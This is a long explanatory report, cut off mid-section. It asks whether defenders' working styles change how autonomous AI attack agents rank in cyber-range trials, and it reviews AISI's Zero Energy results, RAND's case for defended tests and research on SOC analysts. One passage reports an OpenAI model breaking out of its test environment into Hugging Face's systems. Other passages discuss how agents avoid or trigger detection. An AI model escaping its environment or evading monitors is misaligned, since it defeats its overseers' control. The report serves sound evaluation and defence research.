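# Defender style and its effect on how AI attack agents are ranked

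## Attack trials with human defenders and the question of style

An AI attack agent is an AI model that breaks into computer networks by itself, using tools such as a command line and network scanners and following instructions from the people who run it. Governments, AI companies and security firms test these agents to find out what a real attacker could do with them. In one kind of test, an attack trial with human defenders, the agent breaks into a purpose-built network while a person or team, known as the blue team, watches the network and tries to catch it. The testers then rank the agents by how far each one got.

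Some defenders wait for a tool to raise an alarm, while others search for intruders without one. Defenders also differ in which records they read and how soon they act. These habits make up a defender's style, which is distinct from skill. Two defenders may catch the same number of intruders but different ones. If one style exposes an agent that another style misses, the ranking depends on who was defending.

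### Agents, ranges and blue teams

The agent in such a trial is a system, not only a model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a ranking of AI models as attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen, counts the model, its tools, its degree of autonomy and its harness (the software that passes the model's commands to a machine and returns the results) as parts of the agent. The same model in another harness may scan more widely or work more slowly, so a trial result applies to the combination that the testers ran.

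A cyber range is a simulated network for exercises and tests. Testers of AI models at first relied mostly on simpler capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent attacks a vulnerable server to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its tests, Ghanem (2025) listed the weaknesses of these tasks. They record only whether the agent found the flag. They usually run on a handful of Linux containers that can all reach one another, and they seldom include good defensive monitoring. A range has firewalls between its parts, several operating systems and some dead ends, so an agent has to explore, backtrack, and apply what it learned in one part of the network to another. Ghanem also wanted realistic monitoring on the range, since an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing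 to check.

In a company, the blue team often works in a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch alerts from detection tools and respond to incidents. A trial needs people to do the same job on the range, and they are its main expense.

### One engagement from foothold to outcome

An engagement is one run of one agent against one defender or team. Booz Allen lists the stages of an intrusion as reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the objective, typically control of the domain (the set of Windows machines and accounts under one central administration). Many trials skip the opening stages and give the agent a foothold, a first machine inside the network.

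In an invented eight-hour engagement, the agent starts on an office computer with an ordinary employee's rights. Within ten minutes it has scanned the neighbouring machines. The scan leaves a trace in the network records (the logs of traffic between machines), and a detection tool raises an alert. The analyst on duty closes the alert, knowing that the IT department runs similar scans every week. The agent then copies a support technician's password from the computer's memory and uses it to log in to a file server. The host records (the logs of what happens on each machine) include the login, but no tool flags it, because technicians log in to file servers every day.

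In the third hour another analyst notices that the technician's account has logged in to nine machines in four minutes, and phones the technician, who is at lunch. The blue team has now detected the intrusion but not contained it. The analysts disable the account and disconnect the file server, but the agent has meanwhile set up a second way in on a print server and continues from there. The analysts may find the print server and shut the agent out, the agent may reach the domain's administrator account first, or the eight hours may run out with the agent still inside but short of its goal.

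A high volume of activity can also give an agent away in a real intrusion. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face noticed quickly. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary *AI in Cyber Conflict* attributes the quick detection to the agent's 17,600 actions within four days, about three a minute. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case, with no quieter agent on the same network for comparison.

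### Outcome measures

Testers can score an engagement in at least four ways. The simplest is whether the agent reached its goal, which gives a success rate over many engagements. The second, steps completed, gives partial credit by counting how many checkpoints the agent passed on the route to the goal. This works well when the organisers planted the route themselves, but on a range with no planted route they have no agreed list of steps to count.

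Time to detection runs from the agent's first action to the moment a defender concludes that an intruder is present. The first alert is too early to stop the clock. In the invented engagement, it came after ten minutes, but detection came in the third hour. Testers should count engagements without a detection as "longer than eight hours". If they leave these out of the average, an agent that one blue team caught after an hour and nine others never caught has an average time to detection of one hour. Testers also need to record false accusations, because otherwise a defender who declares an intrusion every morning would appear to detect intruders quickly.

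Damage before containment is the machines and accounts the agent controlled, and the data it had copied, when the blue team shut it out. Scoring it requires deciding how many office computers count as much as one domain controller (a server that checks logins for the whole domain), and that decision can affect the ranking.

The measures can rank agents differently even when the defenders stay the same. Suppose one agent reaches its goal in two hours, although the blue team detects it after one, while another stays hidden for all eight hours but never reaches the goal. The first ranks higher on success and the second on stealth.

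### The question as a two-by-two table

Suppose two agents, A and B, each face an alert-driven responder, who investigates in response to an alarm, and a threat hunter, who searches without one. Each percentage below is the share of engagements in which the agent reaches its goal. The numbers are invented, and each pattern has its own two-by-two table.

| Pattern | Agent | Against the alert-driven responder | Against the threat hunter |
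|---|---|---|---|
| Better defender | A | 70% | 40% |
| | B | 70% | 40% |
| Better agent | A | 40% | 40% |
| | B | 60% | 60% |
| Interaction | A | 30% | 70% |
| | B | 80% | 40% |

In the better-defender pattern, the hunter stops both agents more often than the responder does, but the agents tie with each other against either defender. In the better-agent pattern, agent B leads by 20 points against either defender. In both cases, a tester could use only one defender and still rank the agents correctly.

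In the interaction pattern, B leads A by 50 points against the responder and trails by 30 against the hunter. An interaction is the part of a result that depends on the pairing of agent and defender. In a table of this size, the tester can measure it as the difference between the two gaps, 50 − (−30) = 80 points, which is zero in the other two patterns. Averages hide the interaction. Over both defenders, A reaches its goal in 50% of engagements and B in 60%, so B looks somewhat better. Over both agents, each defender lets through 55% of attacks, so the defenders look equal. Yet a tester who hired only hunters would rank A first by 30 points.

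An interaction that reverses the order of two agents, as this one does, is called a crossover. If B had led by 50 points against the responder and by 10 against the hunter, there would still be an interaction, but B would lead against both. The size of that milder interaction depends partly on the scale, since going from 85% to 95% may be as hard as going from 40% to 60%. A crossover remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

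Any of these patterns can arise by chance when each cell holds only a few engagements. Agents do not behave the same way every time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges for testing AI models, reports instability across repeated runs of the same systems.

### What the large public tests measured

The best-known public tests put no human defender on the network, so they can't show how defender style affects the ranking of attack agents. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged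 16.

The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts, such as loud scans. Two agents with the same number of steps could therefore have differed greatly in how visible they were. AISI acknowledged that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

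Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range was built to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network that experts had reviewed for security and in which nobody had planted an attack route. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on an attacker's machine with network access but no login to the company's domains. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the chief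 administrator account in the research domain.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. Success rate therefore separates Sol from the other two but does not rank those two against each other. The perfect scores also do not prove that the two are equally reliable, since an agent that succeeds only 78% of the time would still win 12 runs in a row about once in 20 tries.

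GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest single run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Speed might help an agent against a blue team by leaving the analysts less time, but it may also produce more suspicious events per hour, which some defenders would notice sooner. The results cannot show which effect is stronger because no defenders were monitoring the runs.

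Zero Energy did have automated endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. It had no SOC and no human or AI responder, as Zorz reports, so any alert went unanswered. Several other features of the range would matter to a defender:

- A fault in the router's configuration let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer hosts, which removed a stage at which a blue team might have seen them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the next version will test an outside start and an existing foothold separately.
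- The network had no real users. Real staff create everyday traffic in which an intruder can hide, and which also wastes the time of analysts who investigate it.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The models' own cyber safeguards were off as well.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or better harnesses might take the models further. That is true of the models' ability to break in, but Zero Energy provides neither a lower nor an upper bound on their ability to do so unnoticed.

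Other large tests mostly report the same kind of number. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares success rates on CyScenarioBench, a suite of full attack workflows, where the average rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. One group of shorter challenges in the assessment covers evasion, but the headline results don't compare defender styles. *AgentCyberRange* reports that agents trigger honeypots (decoy machines that no honest user has reason to touch) and leave warning signals under defensive pressure. Those signals lead to detection only if a defender reads them. A few studies have put defenders on the range, including *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which used AI agents as defenders.

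### RAND's case for active defenders

Like AISI, the research organisation RAND argues for adding defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reuses capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier RAND experiment, in which human participants with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every one in under an hour, with simple prompts and for less than $20 in total. The RAND team infers that such challenges are close to saturation, the point at which every strong agent gets full marks, and that ranges full of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow. They think relevant tests will likely need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

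They acknowledge that tests with human defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. The study did not test Claude Code against a defender, so the case for defended tests rests on the failure of undefended ones. Zero Energy has strengthened that case since June, because even a hardened range with no one responding produced a tie at the top on its first use.

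Skill is the only property of the defenders that the RAND summary mentions. A tester who followed its reasoning would recruit defenders of equal skill, or measure skill and adjust for it. That is enough if defenders differ only as they do in the better-defender pattern, where the stronger one lowers every agent's score equally. Matching or adjusting for skill does not prevent a crossover, because the responder and the hunter in the interaction pattern are equally good on average, yet a different agent appears more dangerous against each. The level of skill also affects the ranking, because agents tie when defenders are too weak to catch any of them or strong enough to catch them all, whatever the defenders' style.

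## How defenders differ in the way they look for intruders

Defenders differ in what they investigate, which records they open first and how soon they act, and these choices can combine in any way. A threat hunter may read mainly network records and cut off a suspected intruder's access within minutes, while an alert-driven responder may start with host records and wait an hour before acting. Researchers have studied these choices mostly through interviews and small experiments in which analysts sort alerts. Those experiments used stored alerts or replayed attacks instead of a live intruder, so they show more about how defenders work than about which intruders they catch.

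### Starting from an alarm or from a hypothesis

An alert-driven responder starts at nine o'clock with, say, 24 alerts in the queue. The top one flags an office computer for scanning other computers on the network. The responder looks up the computer, checks whether the same alert has fired before and why, reads any other alerts from that machine, and then closes the case or passes it to a senior colleague. At about 15 minutes per alert, the responder has dealt with four by ten o'clock, and new ones have arrived.

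Fifteen minutes per alert is realistic. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating such investigations, reports that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. The SOC it describes still had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after automatic filtering. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours a day, enough to occupy nine analysts for a full shift. More than half of the 596 sampled alerts had no precedent, so analysts could not look up how a colleague had closed a similar one.

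An alarm gives the responder a machine, a time and a reason for suspicion, and the tools behind it run day and night. The responder misses whatever the tools don't flag, and also some of what they do, because time is short and most alarms are false. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands in which one analyst dismissed an alert about real botnet traffic because the connection contained only ten packets. The analyst was applying a 50-packet threshold meant for password guessing, a different kind of attack.

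A threat hunter spends the same hour testing a hypothesis, for instance that an intruder with a support technician's stolen password will log in to more machines than the technician normally does. The hunter pulls a week of login records, counts the machines that each account reached per hour, and gets 40 unusual cases. Backup software and a weekend update explain some of them. At five minutes per case, the hunter has cleared 12 by ten o'clock and has not looked at the alert queue. If an intruder is using a technician's account, the hunter will probably find the intruder even if no tool raised an alarm. If the intruder got in some other way, the search finds nothing, and the hunter can't tell whether the network is clean or the hypothesis was wrong.

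A list of 40 cases with at most one intruder in it is acceptable for a hunter but would be unworkable for a responder. The hunter goes through the list once, in a little over three hours, and can then exclude the backup accounts and run a narrower search. If the same search became a permanent alert that fired 40 times a day, it would take ten hours of analyst time daily at 15 minutes per alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, traces alert fatigue to this conflict between rules broad enough to miss few threats and the limited number of analysts. When a SOC narrows its rules to save responders time, responders also stop seeing the weaker signals.

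False alerts are still a problem for threat hunters. All 22 experienced hunters interviewed for *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers* (Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues, 2024), most of them in the United States and Britain, said so. One described a rule about PowerShell, a Windows command tool, that kept firing. The client insisted that nobody used PowerShell, but it turned out that a senior administrator did. Another described alerts set off by colleagues abroad who were working on a Sunday with their phones switched off, so nobody could ask them what they were doing.

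Hunters also depend heavily on stored records. Eleven of the 22 complained of incomplete or poor data, and one had expected 30 days of logs but found only seven.

The interviews show some overlap between how hunters and responders work. Of the 22 hunters, 17 worked from scenarios of how an attacker might behave, seven from outside intelligence such as known malicious addresses, and six at random, following a hunch or rereading old logs that someone had judged harmless. Many mixed these methods. Those who worked from scenarios often wrote a rule, ran it over the data they had collected, and investigated when it fired. They were also responding to alarms, but ones they had built to test their own ideas. An alert-driven responder gets the initial suspicion from a tool that was already running.

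Sources differ on how often defenders find intruders by hunting for them. In *84% of Organizations’ SOC Analysts are Unknowingly Investigating the Same Incidents*, a survey published by the security vendor Devo, 47% of respondents said they discovered incidents mainly through alerts and 33% mainly through proactive investigation. In *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, Spring and Illari (2018) call detection by a human without an automated alert rare and say it usually happens while analysts are investigating another incident that a tool had caught, but they give no count. Both could be right if the survey's respondents counted discoveries they made while following up an alert as proactive. A tester who recruits "threat hunters" by job title may therefore get people who rarely search for intruders without an alert to start from.

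### Opening host records or network records first

Suppose two defenders are both told that an office computer has been contacting an unfamiliar internet address every ten minutes. One of them opens that computer's records and within 20 minutes finds the program making the connections, the email attachment that launched it and the user who opened the attachment. This defender doesn't yet know whether any other computer has the same problem. Finding out requires searching every other machine for the program, and some of those machines may not send their logs anywhere.

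The other defender opens the network records and learns within ten minutes that three computers have contacted the address since Tuesday, and how much data each sent. The defender can't read the encrypted traffic or tell from the connection log which program or person was responsible, and spends the rest of the hour getting access to the three machines.

Given time, both defenders reach the same answer, but the order in which they look matters when the first thing they find seems harmless. The host-first defender may see a familiar program name and close the case without learning about the other two computers. The network-first defender may recognise the address as belonging to a large cloud provider and close the case without seeing the program.

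The best evidence on why defenders rely more on host data or on network data comes from *How do information security workers use host data?* (Bridges, Jannacone and colleagues, 2018), which reports interviews of about an hour each with 13 people from five SOCs. Some participants worked for organisations that did not own the computers on their network, so they could collect little from those machines and relied on network data. Where the organisation owned the computers, the SOC could monitor them all, though it usually gathered more from servers than from office machines, and more from Windows than from Linux or Mac computers. Encryption led defenders towards host data, because when they can no longer read the traffic they have to look at the machines that send and receive it.

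Several participants wanted tools that would connect the two kinds of record. Two asked for a system that would automatically look up the program behind a suspicious network event, which analysts did by hand. The interviews concerned host data, so they show which records defenders had and wanted, but not which ones defenders opened first.

Training can also set the order in which defenders examine evidence. The slides for *Network Threat Hunting* (2021), a course from the vendor Active Countermeasures, teach hunters to start on the network and then move to the system logs. The hunter records traffic where the company's network meets the internet, first checks whether the connection between each pair of internal and external addresses is persistent, and drops any that aren't persistent. For the rest, the hunter looks for odd use of the protocol, checks the reputation of the outside address,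 and only then investigates the internal machine. The course recommends ignoring traffic between internal machines because it produces too many false positives, and calls for at least 12 hours of data, ideally 24.

A hunter who follows this routine can cover a large company with few false alarms, but will overlook an intruder who moves between office computers until the intruder's connection to the outside stands out. The routine needs at least 12 hours of data, so an eight-hour engagement would make a good hunter trained this way look like a poor one.

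### Watching longer or containing at once

A defender who prefers to contain an intrusion at once acts like the blue team in the invented engagement described earlier, which disabled the technician's account and disconnected the file server. That stops the damage if the account is the intruder's only way in. If there is a second way in, like the print server in that engagement, the defender has alerted the intruder and lost the trail that led to it.

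A defender who prefers to watch leaves the account alone and follows its logins for 40 minutes. The logins lead to the print server, and the defender shuts both routes together, but the intruder has had 40 more minutes to copy files. The account may instead belong to an honest technician installing updates. In that case the watching defender, unlike the quick one, has avoided locking a colleague out in the middle of the job.

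Researchers know less about this choice than about the other two. The hunters Badva and colleagues interviewed said they act immediately on severe threats if they have the authority, and otherwise call or email the client with suggested steps. Eleven of the 22 worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, and six worked for firms that do both this and in-house work. For many of them, the time to containment therefore includes the time the client takes to answer. The interviews give no figures in minutes.

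Spring and Illari reviewed advice on incident analysis from international standards bodies and the US intelligence community, and found plenty on how to carry out particular tasks but little on how to set priorities when time is limited. A defender deciding whether to watch for another ten minutes probably relies on habit, the employer's rules or the severity of the case, but none of these studies measured how much each affects the decision. Trial organisers can remove one source of delay by letting defenders disconnect machines without asking permission.

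### Measuring a defender's style

Testers cannot rely on defenders to describe their own methods. *The analyst mindset* (Sanders, 2021), a dissertation based on interviews with expert analysts, starts from the observation that even skilled analysts often cannot explain how they find intruders. It describes an investigation as a cycle in which the analyst forms a question, interprets the evidence, judges whether the event is malicious, and chooses the next action. A defender's style would appear mainly in the questions and the choice of actions, which a computer can log.

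In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases built from the SOC's own alarms, and asked whether each was a real threat and why. The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. A questionnaire about defender style would rely on the same kind of self-report.

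A trial can instead compute three indicators from what the defenders do:

| Indicator | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investigations begun without an alert | Investigations in which the defender had not opened an alert about that machine or account, divided by all investigations | Rules that a hunter writes during a hunt look like alerts; a long queue leaves no time to hunt |
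| Share of queries to host records | Searches in host logs divided by all searches, with the first search of each investigation also counted separately | Some machines keep no logs; one broad network search can replace 20 host searches |
| Time from first suspicion to containment | Minutes from the moment the defender marks a machine or account as suspect to the moment the defender disables or disconnects it | Waiting for permission; suspects that the defender never contains |

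Suppose a defender opens 12 investigations during an engagement, three of them (25%) without an alert, and runs 60 searches, 45 of them in host records (a host share of 75%). If ten of the 12 investigations began with a network search, this defender is network-first and then searches a few machines in depth. The table counts first searches separately because the host share alone would make this defender look host-first.

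Logs don't show when a defender first suspects an intruder, so the defender has to press a button or write a note at that moment. The time from then until the defender acts reflects how much certainty the defender wants before acting. Unlike time to detection, it does not depend on how visible the intruder was at first. Testers should also record this time for innocent suspects, because a defender who disconnects everything within two minutes will have a fast time but will also disrupt colleagues' legitimate work.

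An indicator describes a habit only if it stays roughly the same from one engagement to the next. A defender who starts 20% to 30% of investigations without an alert in each of four engagements has a stable way of working. If that share instead varies from 0% to 70%, the defender is probably responding to the length of the queue.

### Personal habit, job role and supplied tools

Defenders can score the same on an indicator for different reasons. A defender may start every investigation from an alert out of preference or because the job consists of answering alerts. SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the first tier sorts alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for threats and does forensic work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), for which researchers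 spent about 14 months in a university's SOC, describes first-tier work in detail. The 10 to 20 student analysts there reviewed alerts, gathered evidence, decided whether to escalate and wrote up the result. All of them would count as alert-driven if measured during a shift, including any who would gladly hunt for threats if they had the time.

Tools have a similar effect. In the experiment that Kersten and colleagues presented at SOUPS, a usable security conference, the analysts worked in a SOC that monitored only network traffic, so all of them were network-first by necessity. Badva and colleagues found that a hunter's choice of method depended on the available resources and data, the organisation's requirements, and the hunter's own skills and experience.

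To isolate the effect of personal habit, researchers have to hold role, training and tools constant and see what variation is left. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*. Their five first-tier analysts came from the same university programme, had about three months' experience in the same SOC, and had completed the same training. The researchers used 178 harmless alerts from the SOC's real data and 22 alerts generated by replaying the traffic of ten attacks. Each analyst investigated 80 of the 200 alerts while thinking aloud, and two analysts covered each alert, making 400 investigations. The researchers coded what information the analysts looked at and in what order.

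The process still differed between analysts and between types of alert. This is good evidence that people with the same background and tools develop different working methods, though it comes from five people at one SOC, and thinking aloud may itself change how a person works. The variation by alert type is a reason not to treat an analyst's first move as a fixed trait, because the same analyst may start with one kind of record for suspected malware and another for a scan. All five were responding to alerts, so the study doesn't show whether some people are inclined by temperament to hunt for intruders without one.

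In a second experiment in the same study, the researchers built a system that guides analysts through the relevant information and tested it with four other analysts in 36 investigations. For alerts from real attacks, analysts gathered all the relevant information in significantly fewer actions when they used the system.

How a tester can vary defenders' style depends on what causes it. If style comes mostly from role and tools, the tester can assign it by telling half of the defenders to ignore the alert queue or by giving them only network records. If it comes mostly from habit, responders assigned to hunt will be doing an unfamiliar job, so the tester has to recruit people who already work in the required style.

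### Whether style is separate from skill

Skill is how often a defender gets the answer right, and style is how the defender goes about it. The two are not fully separate, because changing the method can change the success rate. Kersten and colleagues showed this in a 2023 experiment with ten first-tier analysts, all newly hired by the same SOC. Five followed a set four-stage process in which they checked whether the alert was relevant, looked at related alerts, studied the affected machine, and then looked for evidence of a successful attack. The other five worked in their own way. Each analyst judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a senior analyst, who had judged 50 of the 200.

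Analysts with the set process were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. The entire gain came from real attacks, where analysts with the process recognised 39 out of 44 and those without it recognised 29. Both groups were right on 53 of the 56 harmless alerts. The process helped, for example, with an alert of a type that the SOC's analysts had learned to regard as a false alarm. Two analysts without the process dismissed it. An analyst with the process also said such alerts were "never interesting for us", but looked at the related alerts, as the process required, and escalated it.

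The researchers assigned the first five recruits to the process and the next five to the comparison group, rather than assigning them at random, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed. Still, a better method very probably raised accuracy, so some differences in style are also differences in skill. A difference in skill alone is not enough for a crossover, which requires a method that catches more of one kind of intruder and fewer of another.

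The experiment found no significant effect of the individual analyst on accuracy, but it was too small to detect a modest one, so it doesn't show that people with the same training are interchangeable. Each analyst had only 20 graded alerts, and with a true accuracy of 82%, chance alone typically moves a score on 20 alerts by eight or nine points. Scores without the set process ranged from 70% to 90%, which is about what one would expect if all five analysts were equally good, but is also compatible with real differences of ten points.

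Overall scores can also hide differences in the kinds of errors defenders make. Two analysts in the comparison group each got 18 of their 20 graded alerts right. One missed two real attacks and raised no false alarms, while the other missed one attack and escalated one harmless alert. They made too few errors, and saw different alerts, so this doesn't prove that their styles differed.

Measuring an analyst's skill may take more than one number. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts with more expertise or confidence did not give more accurate explanations. An analyst who makes the right decision for the wrong reason may fail when the next alarm looks similar but has a different cause, and a score for correct decisions does not measure this risk.

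A precise test starts from the assumption that one score is enough. Statisticians write this as a simple model:

log-odds of a catch = defender's skill − intrusion's difficulty

The log-odds is a probability rewritten so that it can take any value from minus to plus infinity. In the model, defenders can differ in skill and intrusions can differ in difficulty, but the order of difficulty must be the same for every defender. If a noisy scan is easier to catch than a stolen password for one defender, it must be easier for all of them.

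In an invented example, a group of responders catches 9 of 10 noisy intrusions and 3 of 10 quiet ones, while a group of hunters catches 5 of 10 noisy intrusions and 7 of 10 quiet ones. Each group catches 12 out of 20, so both get the same skill score. The model must then predict the same results for both groups. Its best prediction is 7 noisy catches and 5 quiet ones, which is off by two in every case. No other scores would fit both groups, because noisy intrusions are easier than quiet ones for the responders and harder for the hunters.

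To refute the one-score model, researchers would need defenders of both styles to face the same intrusions, so that a difference in what they caught could not come from a difference in cases. The defenders would have to face enough intrusions to rule out luck. The researchers would also have to record each defender's style before looking at the results, since otherwise they could call anyone who caught a quiet intruder a hunter.

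None of the analyst studies described here has all three. Moosmann and colleagues rightly gave every analyst the same six cases, but they did not record the analysts' working methods, and 12 answers per case are too few. The 2025 study by Kersten and colleagues recorded working methods in detail, but only two analysts saw each alert, all five were first-tier responders, and the attacks were recordings that could not react to the analysts.

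## What an intrusion shows in alerts, host records and network records

A defender can catch an intruder only at a step that leaves a trace where the defender looks, and different steps leave traces in different places. A scan of many machines creates many network records but few host records, while copying a password from a computer's memory sends nothing over the network. A defender's preference for one kind of record therefore affects which steps they can see and how quickly they investigate.

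### Records, rules and alerts

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques that is the standard reference for matching attacks to records. It also defines the kinds of record, called data components, in which defenders can find each technique. Logon Session Creation, for example, is the record of a session opening after a successful login. Network Traffic Flow summarises a connection by its two addresses, the ports (numbered channels through which a machine offers its services), the times and the amount of data. Network Traffic Content is the full recording of what the machines sent each other.

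Until late 2025, the catalogue used broader headings such as Process, File and Network Traffic, which MITRE called data sources. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 18 retired those headings and introduced analytics, which describe a pattern to look for in particular records. One analytic for network devices describes a change to a firewall's rules followed by unexpected traffic between parts of the network that should be separate. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version, from October 2026, has 106 data components and 1,770 analytics for company networks.

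A detection tool raises an alert when records match one of its rules. The alert adds the rule-writer's judgement that the pattern deserves attention, but no new evidence. An event raises no alert if no machine recorded it, if nobody wrote a rule for it or if the SOC switched the rule off. In the last two cases, a threat hunter can still find the event because the record exists.

### One intrusion from scan to theft

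In an invented example, an intruder scans a company's public servers from the internet and finds a web server with a known flaw. The intruder uses the flaw to run commands on the server, finds a technician's password in a script there, and uses it to log in to nine internal machines. One of them is a file server, and the intruder copies three gigabytes of customer files from it to a rented machine abroad. The table gives the usual traces of each step, with MITRE's component names in italics. The alert column is the least certain, because every SOC has its own rules.

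| Step | Host records | Network records | Alert | In none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A few entries from services that log the contact (*Application Log Content*) | One address trying many machines and ports within minutes (*Network Traffic Flow*) | Common, but harmless scans raise the same one | What the intruder learned from the replies |
| First access | The web program starts a command shell (*Process Creation*); new files appear (*File Creation*) | The request that exploited the flaw, if the sensor can read it (*Network Traffic Content*); then a connection from the server to an unfamiliar address | Likely for a known flaw or known malicious program | The intruder's preparations on other machines |
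| Stolen credentials | A program opens the file with the password (*File Access*) or reads another program's memory (*Process Access*) | Nothing, if the password was already on the machine | Possible for memory reading, rare for opening a file | Any use of the password outside the company |
| Movement between machines | A successful login on each machine (*Logon Session Creation*) | Connections between internal machines, if a sensor sits between them (*Network Traffic Flow*) | Rare for one valid login, possible for many within minutes | That the person using the account is not its owner |
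| Data theft | Files opened on the server (*File Access*, *Network Share Access*), if the company logs this | The amount of data and the address that received it (*Network Traffic Flow*) | Possible for a large transfer or a known malicious address | What the intruder did with the copies |

If the intruder tries 50 ports on each of 200 public addresses, the network records contain 10,000 attempts from one source. Each server receives only 50 of them, and perhaps two or three reach a service that keeps a log, so a defender reading one server's logs finds a few unremarkable lines. The scan is at the top of the list if the defender ranks the sources in the network records by number of attempts.

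The password theft happens inside the web server, so even a complete recording of the network traffic contains nothing about it. Host records help only if somebody chose to collect them. Windows, for example, logs the opening of a file only where an administrator has turned on auditing for that file.

An intruder moving between machines produces a suspicious burst of logins, as in the engagement described earlier. Each machine records only one of these logins, so a defender can see the burst only by collecting the logins in one place or by monitoring connections between the machines. A sensor at the company's internet connection records neither the logins nor those connections.

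Host and network records also overlap more than the columns suggest. MITRE's Network Connection Creation component covers a system or process opening a connection. A host sensor that logs this event can record which program opened a suspicious connection, which the SOC analysts Bridges and colleagues interviewed had to look up by hand. Another component, Host Status, covers the health of the monitoring software, which a defender needs to know to distinguish a quiet machine from one whose sensor has failed.

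### An investigator with one log

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tests how deeply an AI system investigates security alerts. The system's only log was CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, which records requests such as creating a machine, changing a permission or taking on another account's role. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, took 129 incident patterns from the company's response records and replayed them in test accounts, with variations, to produce 475 attacks and 319 false alarms.

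Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each attack should establish. A fact counted as a novel finding if the alert did not contain it and the investigator had to query a tool to learn it. Coverage is the share of the listed novel findings that appeared in the investigator's report.

| Type of case | Novel findings covered | Attacks recognised | False alarms dismissed |
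|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 41.9% | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Brute force (password guessing) | 35.7% | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Misconfiguration | 25.2% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 18.0% | 96.3% | 47.8% |

Unauthorised access to a cloud account consists largely of requests to the service, which CloudTrail records. A malicious file runs inside a machine, and CloudTrail does not record which programs start or which files change there. The investigator still recognised 96.3% of these attacks, probably because the alert had already pointed to them, but it dismissed fewer than half of the false alarms. Clearing a suspicious program requires evidence of what the program did, and the investigator did not have the host records that contained it.

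Begimher and colleagues name the missing host records as the direct cause of the low coverage. They are probably right about much of the gap, but their study compared four types of attack with one log, so it does not isolate that cause. The engineers had already removed findings that they thought unreasonable to expect from the available logs, so some of the remaining difference may come from how much inference each type of attack requires. A firm answer would require testing the same attacks with and without host logs. The researchers plan to add host logs. Their paper also gives 41.9% as the overall coverage, but that is the figure for the type with the highest coverage. The average weighted by number of attacks is about 34%.

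### Two sets of alert rules and two attacks

A SOC's choice of rules can also hide an attack without removing any record of it. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) tested this in *SAIBERSOC* with 124 master's students at a European technical university, who worked as first-tier analysts in 63 small groups. The students used the university's own SOC software, which monitored only network traffic.

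The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of two configurations. One used the detection software's default set of 19,731 active rules. In the other, they had switched off 2,753 rules about policy violations, such as the use of chat programs or the anonymity network Tor, which were not the SOC's concern at an open university. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules, so both configurations produced the same alerts about the attacks and differed only in the number of irrelevant alerts.

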